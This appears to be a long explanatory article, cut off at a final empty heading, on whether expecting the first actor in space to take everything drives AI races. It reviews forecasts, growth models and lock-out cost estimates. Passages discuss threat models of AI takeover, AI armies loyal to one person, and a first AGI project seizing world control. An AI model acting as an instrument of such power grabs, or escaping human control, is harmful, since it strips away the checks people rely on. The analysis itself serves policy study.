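# Does expecting the first actor in space to take everything drive AI races on Earth?

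## What the expectation is and where it comes from

The winner-take-all expectation is the belief that the first actor to expand into space, whether a state, a company or a small group of people, will gain and keep nearly all the resources there. It entered the debate about artificial intelligence through the argument that advanced AI will make large-scale industry in space possible, perhaps soon, and that the first to build that industry will be able to hold on to what it takes. The race for advanced AI on Earth would therefore be a race for nearly everything. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one of the plainest statements of the second claim, saying that whoever gets to space first controls vast resources and can use them to impose its will further out.

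Any step in this reasoning may be wrong. AI progress could stall, space industry could prove slow to build, rivals could keep pace, or the first arrival could struggle to defend what it takes. People who accept every step expect a space grab, in which someone takes resources beyond Earth before rivals can and without their agreement.

### How AI would bring space within reach

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact than that within a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes two accelerations that connect such AI with space.

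An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does most AI research and progress speeds up sharply. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort rises by about 4% a year. The computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold each year, and the hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so the research effort that AI can supply grows about 25-fold. This growth adds little to the world's total research effort until AI contributes about as much as humans do. They estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take about a 600-fold rise in total effort. In their conservative case, AI effort grows only fivefold a year, and total effort still rises about ten-million-fold over the decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold some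 fields back, and they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once robots and AI can build more robots and factories. Human labour currently limits growth because firms can stockpile machines but need people to build and run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that without this limit, output could double every few years or even every few months. Humanity's energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and by their estimate the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times as much energy as we use now. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would need that much within seven years. Further growth would soon strain Earth's resources, which is why people who take the industrial explosion seriously think about space now.

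In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that forecast, even the one among them who expected such AI soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Robots, factories and rockets would still have to be built after such AI arrived.

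### Three prizes

Jordan Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes successive contests for control of Earth, the Solar System and the galaxy, each of which begins only if nobody has won the one before. Although writers often speak of space as a single prize, it helps when asking about AI races to divide it into orbit, the rest of the Solar System and everything beyond, because these differ enormously in size and in how easily a holder could keep them.

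*Space governance*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the cost of lifting a kilogram into space has fallen from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and that SpaceX aims for about $10. More than 10,000 satellites were working in low orbit by mid-2025, and the private space industry is worth just over $300 billion. So the prize in orbit and launch is currently one large industry, plus a good deal of military value.

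Launch matters beyond its own value because nearly everything that people send further out must first leave Earth. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) estimates the costs of two ways a country in that position could try to lock others out. In a soft lock-out, the first mover occupies scarce orbital bands and the best sites on the Moon. This would add an estimated $49–73 billion to a rival's cost of building a comparable presence, or 5–7% on a build of about $1 trillion. In a hard lock-out, the first mover uses interceptors in orbit to destroy rivals' rockets as they climb. This would cost an estimated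 $150–390 billion against today's fixed launch sites, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years.

A surcharge of 5–7% would not stop a determined state. Orbit becomes winner-take-all only if one country is willing to fire on another's rockets and the other fails to stop it by jamming, hacking or bombing.

**The resources of the Solar System.** Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give the figure as "two-billionths", which is roughly four times too high.) Materials relatively scarce on Earth are far more abundant in asteroids, moons and other planets. The usual proposal for collecting the Sun's energy is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built from material mined in space.

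Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, modelled a swarm of solar collectors made from Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels on the surface powers the first mining. Machines take five years to turn the mined material into collectors and place them in orbit, and the collectors beam back energy for more mining. On these assumptions, the whole planet is used up in just over 31 years, most of it in the last four.

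MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to the growth of Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons. The modern Russian state still draws power from that land. According to a footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, latecomers to space would have a further handicap because they would have to escape Earth's gravity, while the first mover's factories would already be in space. A country that took the Solar System might thus gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. The term is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, and he defined it in 2014 as a lead large enough for one actor to achieve "complete world domination".

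Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the Solar System's resources, or only about 60%. Exponential growth alone does not settle this, because the first mover's share also depends on the size of its lead. If two rivals' space industries double at the same pace and neither attacks the other, a lead of one doubling gives the first mover two thirds of the material by the time it runs out. To end up with 99%, the first mover needs a lead of nearly seven doublings, which is about seven years if industry doubles yearly and seven months if it doubles monthly.

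**Other stars and galaxies.** MacAskill and Moorhouse put about 10 billion galaxies within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. Nobody would need to send people. A small probe that could build copies of itself and then factories from local material would do, and they estimate that launching 10 billion probes of 1 kg each, at 99% of the speed of light, would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. The sum is short enough to check:

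- At 99% of light speed the relativistic factor γ = 1/√(1 − 0.99²) is about 7.09.
- The kinetic energy of 1 kg is (γ − 1)mc², or 6.09 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶, which comes to about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. That is the energy of some 130 megatons of TNT.
- Ten billion such probes need about 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules.
- The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so the total is 14 or 15 seconds of sunlight.

This is a bare minimum. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only 4.13 billion galaxies within reach at that speed, and they allowed for losses. They assumed forty probes per galaxy, because dust would destroy most of them on the longest journeys, a launcher that wastes half its energy, and a swarm that captures a third of the Sun's. Their estimate for 1 kg probes is about 24 minutes. The six hours in their title is for a heavier design, a 15-tonne probe with a fusion rocket for braking. The time depends heavily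 on the payload, which they assume is a self-copying machine of 30 grams. With one of 500 tonnes, their upper limit, the launches take between about 750 and 11,400 years of the swarm's whole output. Even that is short compared with the journey, since most of the reachable galaxies are up to 30 billion years away. But the launches need a Dyson swarm, or something like one, so whoever wants the galaxies has to win a large part of the Solar System first.

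MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first arrival would keep a star system, because star systems seem defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Distance makes attacks resource-intensive and gives neighbours less to fight over. A defender might also be able to protect the system by surrounding it with dust, since by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, hitting a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram at 99% of light speed would release as much energy as a grenade. Dust would be less dangerous to a slower attacker, however, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they know of no standard treatment of the question. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that the openness of space favours attack instead.

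MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a first mover travelling near the speed of light could begin settling before anyone could intercept it. This argument holds well for nearby stars but less well for distant galaxies. On a journey of a million light-years, a probe at 99.9% of light speed could leave 9,000 years after one at 99% and still arrive first, though it would need about three and a half times the energy per kilogram.

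People who treat the three prizes as one can easily imagine a prize as large as the galaxies and as close as orbit, but no actual prize is both. A defence ministry has ordinary reasons to care about orbit this decade, but it would need very unusual preferences to care about a galaxy that its probes will not reach for billions of years.

### From *Astronomical Waste* to defence budgets

The idea began in ethics. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses by settling space late. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars, that each could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷. On these assumptions, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential simulated lives. If only biological humans are counted, each second of delay still loses over ten trillion potential lives.

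Bostrom concluded from this that reducing risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can now cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Cutting the risk of never reaching them by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over ten million years. He allowed that someone who cares only about people already alive has to weigh speed against safety, because those people must survive to enjoy the result. A ruler who wants to enjoy the prize personally is closer to that position.

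Neither Bostrom's calculation nor Armstrong and Sandberg's includes rivals. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the human race shares "a collective burning desire" to settle the universe. Their aim was to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is likely and can spread so easily. The question of who does the settling became prominent in later work. 80,000 Hours quotes the writer Holden Karnofsky, who observed that whoever runs the expansion might decide who governs the settlements, and by what values, for billions of years.

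In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse treated the issue as a near-term one. They argued that if a century of technological progress can happen in a decade, governments should settle the rules for offworld resources before that acceleration starts. *How to make the future better*, a related essay, also treats a grab within the Solar System as a policy problem, since a single country or company could use it to turn a temporary lead into permanent material superiority. By October 2026 Stone and colleagues had compared the cost of a lock-out with that of Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is already pursuing, which is estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

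### Whether it is true and whether people act on it

The expectation could do great harm even if it is wrong. A government that believes the first mover will take everything has the same reason to hurry whether or not a soft lock-out would cost its rivals only 5–7% more. Even a government that doesn't believe this may hurry because it fears that a rival does. The expectation could also be correct and have no effect on anyone's conduct today, if the people who run AI programmes have never considered it or do not care. Evidence about physics and launch costs therefore helps predict what would happen in space, but is only weak evidence of how hard anyone is racing on Earth.

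There are four main views on how this expectation affects behavior. MacAskill and Moorhouse count space among their "grand challenges", the consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions that an intelligence explosion would force on the world, and they fear that the prize of space makes racing and power grabs more tempting. Others expect rivals to settle the contest on Earth first, because, as Davidson argues, the leading economy might outgrow all the rest before it needs anything from space. A third, more hopeful view is that the prize is so large that sharing it is more attractive than racing for it, since even a modest guaranteed share would be immense. The fourth is that a leader others have reason to trust should secure space before a worse one does.

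## The view that a space prize makes racing and power grabs more tempting

Leads in technology are normally temporary, because rivals copy the leader or catch up on their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a country or company could use a temporary lead to take resources in space that its rivals could never take back. Anyone who expects this has more to gain from being ahead when those resources come within reach, and more to fear from being behind.

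They count a development as a grand challenge if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The scale runs from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation whose members are all perfectly moral and work together. Anything permanent can meet this threshold easily. If a space grab would destroy a tenth of the value on this scale, preventing it would count as a grand challenge even if the chance of a grab were only 1%.

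### How a short lead could become permanent

The argument begins with one country or company entering the industrial explosion before the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy example to show what a head start might be worth. Two economies follow the same curve, E(t) = e^(t²), on which the growth rate keeps rising, but one is ahead by one unit of time. The ratio between them is e^((t+1)² − t²), or e^(2t+1), so the leader is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2. If growth were exponential, with E(t) = e^t, the leader would stay about 2.7 times larger. The leader's relative advantage therefore grows only if the growth rate keeps rising, which requires more and more energy and material.

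An economy expanding on Earth soon runs into land and minerals that belong to someone. Space has plenty of both and no inhabitants to object. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a leader to look for places without owners, such as the high seas or space, and build massive solar farms there. Rivals would find these hard to remove, even if the leader's legal right to build them was doubtful.

The leader would not have to fight for any of this, or even make other countries poorer than they were before. That makes a space grab harder for other countries to resist than an invasion. Governments know they have to respond at once to an invasion, but a competitor mining asteroids has taken nothing from them yet, so they may wait until it is too strong to stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse think other countries would be more likely to step in early if international law clearly forbade such grabs.

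The final step is that the winner keeps what it has taken. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the first division of the stars to last indefinitely, because they think star systems favour the defender. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 November 2025, Jordan Stone guesses that a defender would need only about a fifth of the energy that an attacker from another star would need, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. An attacker 100 light-years away cannot know what defences its weapons will meet, and has to wait another century after they arrive to find out whether they worked, by which time the defender may have rebuilt.

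These reasons depend on distance and on the defender having had time to prepare. Stone thinks a newly arrived settler would be vulnerable for perhaps twenty years, until it had built a basic Dyson swarm. The reasons also don't apply within the Solar System, where light from the Sun reaches Earth in eight minutes and an attacker could see the results of a strike the same day. A first mover there would have to keep its lead by being much stronger than anyone else. The case for permanent control is therefore weaker for the Solar System than for other stars, even though an actor would have to win the Solar System first.

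### The comparison with Russia

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer one historical precedent, Russia. They say its territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, but they give no source, and the figure is probably too high. Commonly quoted estimates put Muscovy at about 2.8 million square kilometres in 1533 and the Russian Empire at about 22 million in 1900, an eightfold rise. Growth would be about 50-fold if measured from 1462, when Muscovy covered about 430,000 square kilometres.

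Even eightfold growth supports part of the argument, because Russia took a huge area from weaker opponents and has kept most of it through two revolutions and the collapse of the Soviet Union. But Russia didn't take everything. China stopped Russia's advance at the Amur in 1689, and Britain and the United States were building continental empires of their own. The land didn't make Russia dominant either. In 1905 Russia lost a war to Japan, which had about 2% as much territory.

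Someone who accepts the argument could reply that Siberia was slow to yield benefits because it needed settlers, roads and railways, whereas machines that copy themselves could turn an asteroid into industrial power without any people. That is a fair reply, but it makes the case for dominance depend on how fast such machines can multiply, which we can't learn from Russian history.

### Who would do the grabbing

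MacAskill and Moorhouse think an industrial explosion, by making new resources valuable, could reward whoever is most willing to grab them first. Actors with few scruples might end up with a larger share of the world's power by taking what others left alone, and more careful actors might lower their own standards to keep up. Both processes also apply to safety, where a country willing to take shortcuts with dangerous technology may grow faster than one that isn't.

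The first of these depends on careful actors holding back. They probably would not fire on a rival's rockets, but many people regard asteroid mining as harmless, and a cautious government might see no reason to refrain from it. In that case, the opening of space would give ruthless actors no special advantage, but everyone would still be in a hurry.

### Two incentives on Earth

Most of what MacAskill and Moorhouse write about space concerns a race for its resources. They warn of "an all-out race to grab resources" and of actors going rogue for a chance at domination. They say less about how the prospect of this race would affect what people do before anyone can leave Earth. If their argument is right, people have an incentive to reach transformative AI sooner and to seize control of Earth.

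**Reaching transformative AI sooner.** If AI and robots make large-scale space industry possible, whoever has them first can start building first. If two rivals' industries then double at the same pace, a leader that is L doublings ahead ends up with 2^L/(2^L + 1) of the material. This makes the incentive to hurry greatest when the race is close. Level rivals get 50% each, and a lead of one doubling raises the leader's share to two thirds, but a second doubling adds only 13 percentage points and a third adds 9.

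The same formula shows how much of its final share an actor would lose by being cautious. If one of two evenly matched rivals stops for three months to test its AI for safety, and its space industry is delayed by the full three months, its final share falls from 50% to about 46% if industry doubles every year, and to 11% if industry doubles every month. Assuming that the whole delay carries over may overstate the loss, since factories and rockets have their own delays, and a company that finishes its AI three months late might still launch at the same time as its rival. Formal race models can be used to study how much danger an actor would accept to avoid such a loss.

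A space prize would give actors a reason to seize control of Earth, because an actor that controlled Earth could decide who leaves it. That actor would face no rival launches or attacks on its own launch sites, and it would not need to win a race in space. Stone states this incentive in a reply to a comment, describing economic strength on Earth as a way to get ahead in the contest for the Solar System or keep others out of it.

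On this view, AI would also make it easier to seize power at the same time as the prize of space gives plotters more to gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators now depend on supporters who can desert them. An army and a bureaucracy made up of AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check. They think a company at the technological frontier might even build such an army from scratch during an industrial explosion.

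The two halves of the argument partly conflict, however. If a leader can gain an overwhelming advantage by peacefully mining asteroids, it has less need to risk a coup or a war. The incentive to seize Earth is strongest for an actor whose lead is large but brief, and whose rivals can still stop its rockets. It also depends on the actor having ambitions beyond Earth. The resources of other stars would give no extra motive to a would-be dictator who only wants to rule a country.

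### Stone's three contests

In Stone's model, the contest for Earth depends on who controls the most powerful AI, or who first masters machines that can copy themselves. The whole competition ends there if humanity dies out, AI takes over, or a small group gains control and ignores everyone else. Otherwise, the next contest is over the Sun's energy and building a Dyson swarm, which Stone thinks could begin between 2035 and 2060.

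Stone thinks other stars are a poor place to start expanding into space. Suppose two actors have equal means, and one sends a craft to Alpha Centauri while the other starts building a Dyson swarm around the Sun. The craft needs either rockets, which are slow and extremely expensive, or lasers near Earth to speed it up and later slow it down. The swarm's owner could block those lasers. It could also wait until the swarm was finished and then send far more probes, sooner and at higher speed. The quickest way to reach other stars is therefore to harness the Sun's energy first, and the surest way to secure that energy is to control Earth.

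Stone guesses that about 70% of the long-term future will be determined on Earth, 30% in the Solar System, and almost none in the rest of the galaxy. If these are meant as probabilities, they imply that a contest that reaches the Solar System almost always ends there with a winner. Elsewhere in the post, Stone claims less, saying that one actor *could* gain dominance over the Sun's energy and describing continued competition across the galaxy as one of two main possibilities.

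Even as rough estimates, the numbers affect the incentives to race and to grab power. If the winner on Earth also gets the Solar System and the galaxy, the current contest is for all three. If there were instead a second contest in space, the loser on Earth would have another chance. That might make a country falling behind in AI less desperate, but it would also give the leader a reason to finish the contest on Earth before its rivals reached space.

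### How fast a lead would grow

Stone bases the case for a first-mover advantage on Armstrong and Sandberg's model, in which most of the mining happens at the very end. A rival that starts slightly late therefore falls far behind just as the swarm nears completion. In Stone's adaptation of the model, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after some 36 years. Stone suggests that the first mover could use this advantage to destroy the second, perhaps with lasers or high-speed projectiles.

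Stone also estimates what catching up would cost. Once the first collectors are powering the construction of more, the total collector area grows to about 80 times its original size after four years and about 150 times after five. If a company or country spent $500 million on the first collectors, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, and one that noticed after five years would have to spend $75 billion. Stone adds that a rival might not be able to build and launch that much equipment in time, however much it spent.

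Stone picked the $500 million figure at random, and nobody has shown that a self-expanding industry in space could be started for so little. The 80-fold rise in four years is more informative. It means that the collector area triples each year, or doubles about every 7.6 months. A rival that responded after one year would need only three times the original investment, or $1.5 billion. After four years it would need $40 billion, which is about 3% of the estimated cost of Golden Dome and not much for a large state that feels threatened. On these figures, the first mover keeps its lead only if its rivals fail to notice for years, or notice and do nothing.

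One of Stone's numbers is wrong by a wide margin, though the mistake doesn't help the argument. Stone says that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. Taking "Earth" to mean the energy that humanity uses, the calculation is:

- The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so 0.1% of its output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts.
- Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts.
- Dividing the first by the second gives about 19 billion.

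Stone's figure is about 27 times too low, unless the collectors waste more than 96% of the sunlight they receive. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider 0.1% of the Sun's output and assume that 10% of it becomes useful work. That gives about 1.9 billion times present energy use, consistent with their claim of a more than billion-fold increase. By either estimate, the owner of a thousandth of a swarm would have far more energy than everyone on Earth uses today.

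The speed of growth matters much more, and other estimates differ from Stone's. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year if AI did all the thinking, and that later technology might shorten the doubling time to weeks or days. In the Forethought podcast *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the physicist Damon Binder also estimated that doubling would take roughly a year. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. Both estimates are for industry in general, and a factory on an asteroid would face extra difficulties.

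The following table compares different doubling times. The last column uses an example from a comment on Stone's post by Daniel Kokotajlo, the first-named author of *AI 2027*. He asked how long a colony of a billion kilograms would take to grow to 10²³ kilograms, roughly the mass of Mercury.

| Time to double | Lead at which a rival must pay 80 times as much | Time to grow from 10⁹ to 10²³ kg |
|---|---|---|
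| 1 month | 6 months | 4 years |
| 7.6 months (Stone's figures) | 4 years | 29 years |
| 1 year | 6.3 years | 47 years |

If industry in space doubles every year, rivals have more than six years before the price of catching up rises 80-fold. If it doubles every month, they have about six months, and a government might take most of that time to decide how to respond. The table's assumption of steady growth is too simple, since even Stone's collector area less than doubles in the fifth year. The table also starts from a generous billion kilograms, over 2,000 times the mass of the International Space Station.

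### Objections to the three-stage model

Kokotajlo accepts that a Dyson swarm could be built quickly but doubts that one actor would build it alone. If machines can copy themselves in space, they can presumably do it on Earth too, and everyone who has them will be expanding as fast as possible. Kokotajlo agrees that a one-year gap would be decisive and thinks this is why no faction with the necessary technology would let one open. Kokotajlo compares waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

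Stone replied that an actor that was behind on Earth might still overtake the leader by turning to space first. It might already own mines and factories there. Its rivals might be fighting for survival on Earth and have no resources left for space. It might make an enormous investment that other countries thought too costly, or build slowly and quietly until it was too late for them to stop it.

These are possible exceptions, and Kokotajlo's point still seems right for rivals with similar technology. It is a weaker objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, which starts from a case in which one side has a technological lead. His point also makes a single winner less likely without making the race less intense. If everyone rushes to start because a year's delay would be fatal, they are acting on the expectation of a decisive first-mover advantage, even though nobody ends up with it.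 Binder likewise argues in the Forethought podcast that competition makes it hard for anyone to choose slow growth for long.

Another objection concerns secrecy. Stone suggests that a company could pass off the start of a Dyson swarm as asteroid mining. It could turn the collectors, which might be only millimetres thick, edge-on to Earth so that they were almost invisible, or it could work on the far side of the Sun. One commenter replied that most of the technology doesn't exist, and that the people now designing parts of it are as far from a self-copying factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant. The commenter argued that closing that gap quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, and that nobody could hide a programme that size. The commenter also doubted that one actor could keep permanent control while radiation damaged its equipment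 and it struggled to send power and data between planets.

This is convincing about a secret project that starts from today's technology. Stone's scenario comes after transformative AI, which might do much of the research in secret. But Stone gives a secret build-up only about a 20% chance of working, and then only briefly. The argument also works without secrecy. In Stone's illustrative story, one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining openly and legally. By the time one of them starts using its materials to build solar collectors, it is about five years ahead. Other countries can see what is happening but have waited too long to respond.

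Kokotajlo also asked why Stone was so confident that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years. Stone admitted that the range was a subjective opinion, based mostly on an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model. The reworking also accounted for refining materials, and tried asteroids in place of Mercury, orbits closer to the Sun and different construction times. Stone now thought that robots might turn asteroid material into collectors in days or weeks, where Armstrong and Sandberg had allowed five years. Progress might then be limited by a scarce material, such as argon for the engines or an element needed for onboard computers.

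Stone also described those five years as essentially the doubling time in the original model, which cannot be right. Doubling every five years for 31 years would expand Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre of panels to only about 70 square kilometres. In their model, five years is the delay before newly mined material starts supplying energy, and the collector area multiplies many times in each cycle.

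Nobody else can check Stone's range because the reworked model is private. It is roughly what the table gives for doubling times between five and fifteen months, so it isn't absurd, but someone who expects monthly doubling will find it far too long. The range is a good example of a problem raised by Epoch AI. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought much more about how capable AI might become than about how hard a Dyson sphere would be to build, which they rarely work out.

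Stone's stated reasons for keeping the model private were that the work was unfinished and that showing Dyson swarms are easier to build than people think might itself be dangerous. Kokotajlo saw no such danger. Someone who studies the subject closely therefore thinks the expectation might be harmful if it spread, but this is not evidence of how governments or companies behave.

Davidson also commented, doubting that the leading economy would need space to outgrow the rest. Stone replied that space might offer its own advantages, such as ways to shut rivals out, and mentioned a recent post by Moorhouse on the subject, probably *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). But Stone accepted that the contest for the Solar System might not matter very much.

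## The view that the contest will be settled on Earth first

Davidson doubted that the leading economy would need space to gain a decisive strategic advantage, since Earth may have room for so much growth that a leader could gain one there first. It would then be unclear whether a later contest for the Solar System would change much. People who hold this view can agree that the resources of space are immense. They expect whoever wins on Earth to get those resources too, so the prize in space adds little to the reasons companies and states already have for racing.

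Davidson had set out the economics in an August 2025 post that he called speculative. He asked whether one country could outgrow all the others combined without attacking anyone, and left aside the possibility that the others would use force to stop it.

### Why accelerating growth favours the larger economy

As MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example showed, a leader pulls away only if growth keeps speeding up. Davidson expects this once AI can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output. Its growth rate would rise as it grew. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

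His equation for this kind of growth is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output, so the larger economy grows faster. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40 and neither trade nor copy each other's technology. With k = 1/600, the larger one initially grows at 10% a year and the smaller one at 6.7%.

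| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Its share if both grew at one constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 60% |
| 7.5 | 240 | 80 | 75% | 60% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 60% |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 10, so it must stop holding before then. By year 9.9 the larger economy's output is doubling every 25 days, which Davidson thinks is possible near the limits of technology. The smaller economy's output stays below 120 throughout, because 1/Y falls by k every year in both economies and the difference between their reciprocals therefore stays at 1/40 − 1/60, or 1/120.

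The leader reaches a 99% share after growing about 200-fold. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that world energy use could grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. If output grows in proportion to energy use, Earth easily has room for the leader's 200-fold growth.

But this equation makes the growth rate double every time output doubles, which is the fastest acceleration in Davidson and Hadshar's range. Based on how costs fall as production rises in other industries, they estimated that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Three doublings would match the economy as a whole. If it takes n doublings, the growth rate is proportional to Y^(1/n), and repeating the calculation for the same 60–40 start gives very different answers.

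| Doublings of output before the growth rate doubles | Growth the leader needs to reach 90% | Growth the leader needs to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-fold | 200-fold |
| 3 | 420-fold | 16,000-fold |
| 5 | 12,000-fold | 1.8 million-fold |

In the middle case, the leader could reach 90% on Earth but would run short of energy before it reached 99%. In the slowest case, it wouldn't reach 90%. Using energy more efficiently or starting with a bigger lead would help, but a 60–40 advantage may well be too small to settle the contest on Earth.

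A leader might not need 90%. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast from January 2026, Davidson and MacAskill discussed why having twice a rival's output could mean being 30 years ahead in technology, which might be enough for military dominance. In the first table, the larger economy is twice the size of the smaller one by year 5. However, size is a poor guide to technology when the smaller country can copy. The American economy was about twice as large as China's in 2012, at market exchange rates, and this didn't let the United States dominate China.

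### Trade and copying

Trade changes the result because countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so it would fall behind a bloc made up of everyone else. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks AI could take the United States that far, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Eight times 25% is 200%, so he presumably means American output relative to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.)

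An eightfold increase seems generous, since by commonly quoted estimates Britain's share of world output only tripled between 1700 and 1870, from about 3% to 9%. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce 50% of the world's output, which is right on the threshold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade would hurt the leader too. Davidson imagines output everywhere falling to a third of its previous level. An economy doubling every year would recover in 19 months, and one doubling every week would recover in 11 days, so a leader might accept the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

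Davidson worries much more about copying. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting what others had invented. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model trained to reason at length, made such systems easier for others to reproduce. American AI companies would also want foreign customers, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If their AI shows German workers how to build robots in a German factory, the next generation of robots will start out in Germany too. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies richer. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls to hold back authoritarian countries.

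Kokotajlo thought this overestimated how much copying would help. He argued that if a country with superintelligent AI made progress at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need months to take its products apart and understand them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson replied that countries with good AI of their own would copy faster too. The two came closer to agreement when they considered a country six months behind. Davidson estimated that, at the pace described in *AI 2027*, such a country would have about a millionth of the leader's effective computing power, and he accepted that copying might then be too slow.

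They still disagreed about what happens next. Davidson thought progress in AI software might level off while factories had years of growth left, which would give other countries time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the useful economy by then. But he also thought the leader would eventually have to turn its economic advantage into territory, or go to space, to keep the rest of the world from catching up.

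Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, which he puts at about $400 trillion. Starting from $1 trillion, it could reach that in nine months if its capital doubled every month. If its capital doubled once a year, which is closer to his estimate for the first robot factories, it would need almost nine years, and its government would have plenty of time to intervene.

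### Simulated races without space

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated a leader and a follower thousands of times. The leader starts with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware, and this head start lasts between three months and two years. After that, the gap can shrink as the follower copies the leader, or widen because better AI helps build even better AI and higher income pays for more hardware. The model does not include space.

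The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39–62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. About 20% of runs led back towards parity. In the rest, the gap was self-reinforcing but grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. An AI lead that feeds on itself, as in an intelligence explosion, was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap.

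These percentages aren't probabilities. One number in the simulations determines whether an AI lead reinforces itself. Sytsma drew that number uniformly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, and his choice of range is why the lead was self-reinforcing in about five eighths of the runs. The simulations do show that one side can become overwhelmingly dominant without any resources from space, and that a race can remain close for two decades.

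### The first AGI project as a world government

A leader might gain control before it had outgrown its rivals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can. The obvious choice to instruct this AI is the project's own governing board. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the board will control something far more capable than anything its rivals have. The board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It might also take the resources of space and keep others out, but this is only one of the powers that would make it a de facto world government.

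All of this requires an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts a long time and happens mostly inside one project. A company's own government could also take it over first, and other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed for making chips unless they got access to the AI. Forethought expects the prospect of a world government to make excluded countries more likely to steal the AI, cut corners on safety or attack the project.

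### Whether this makes the space prize redundant

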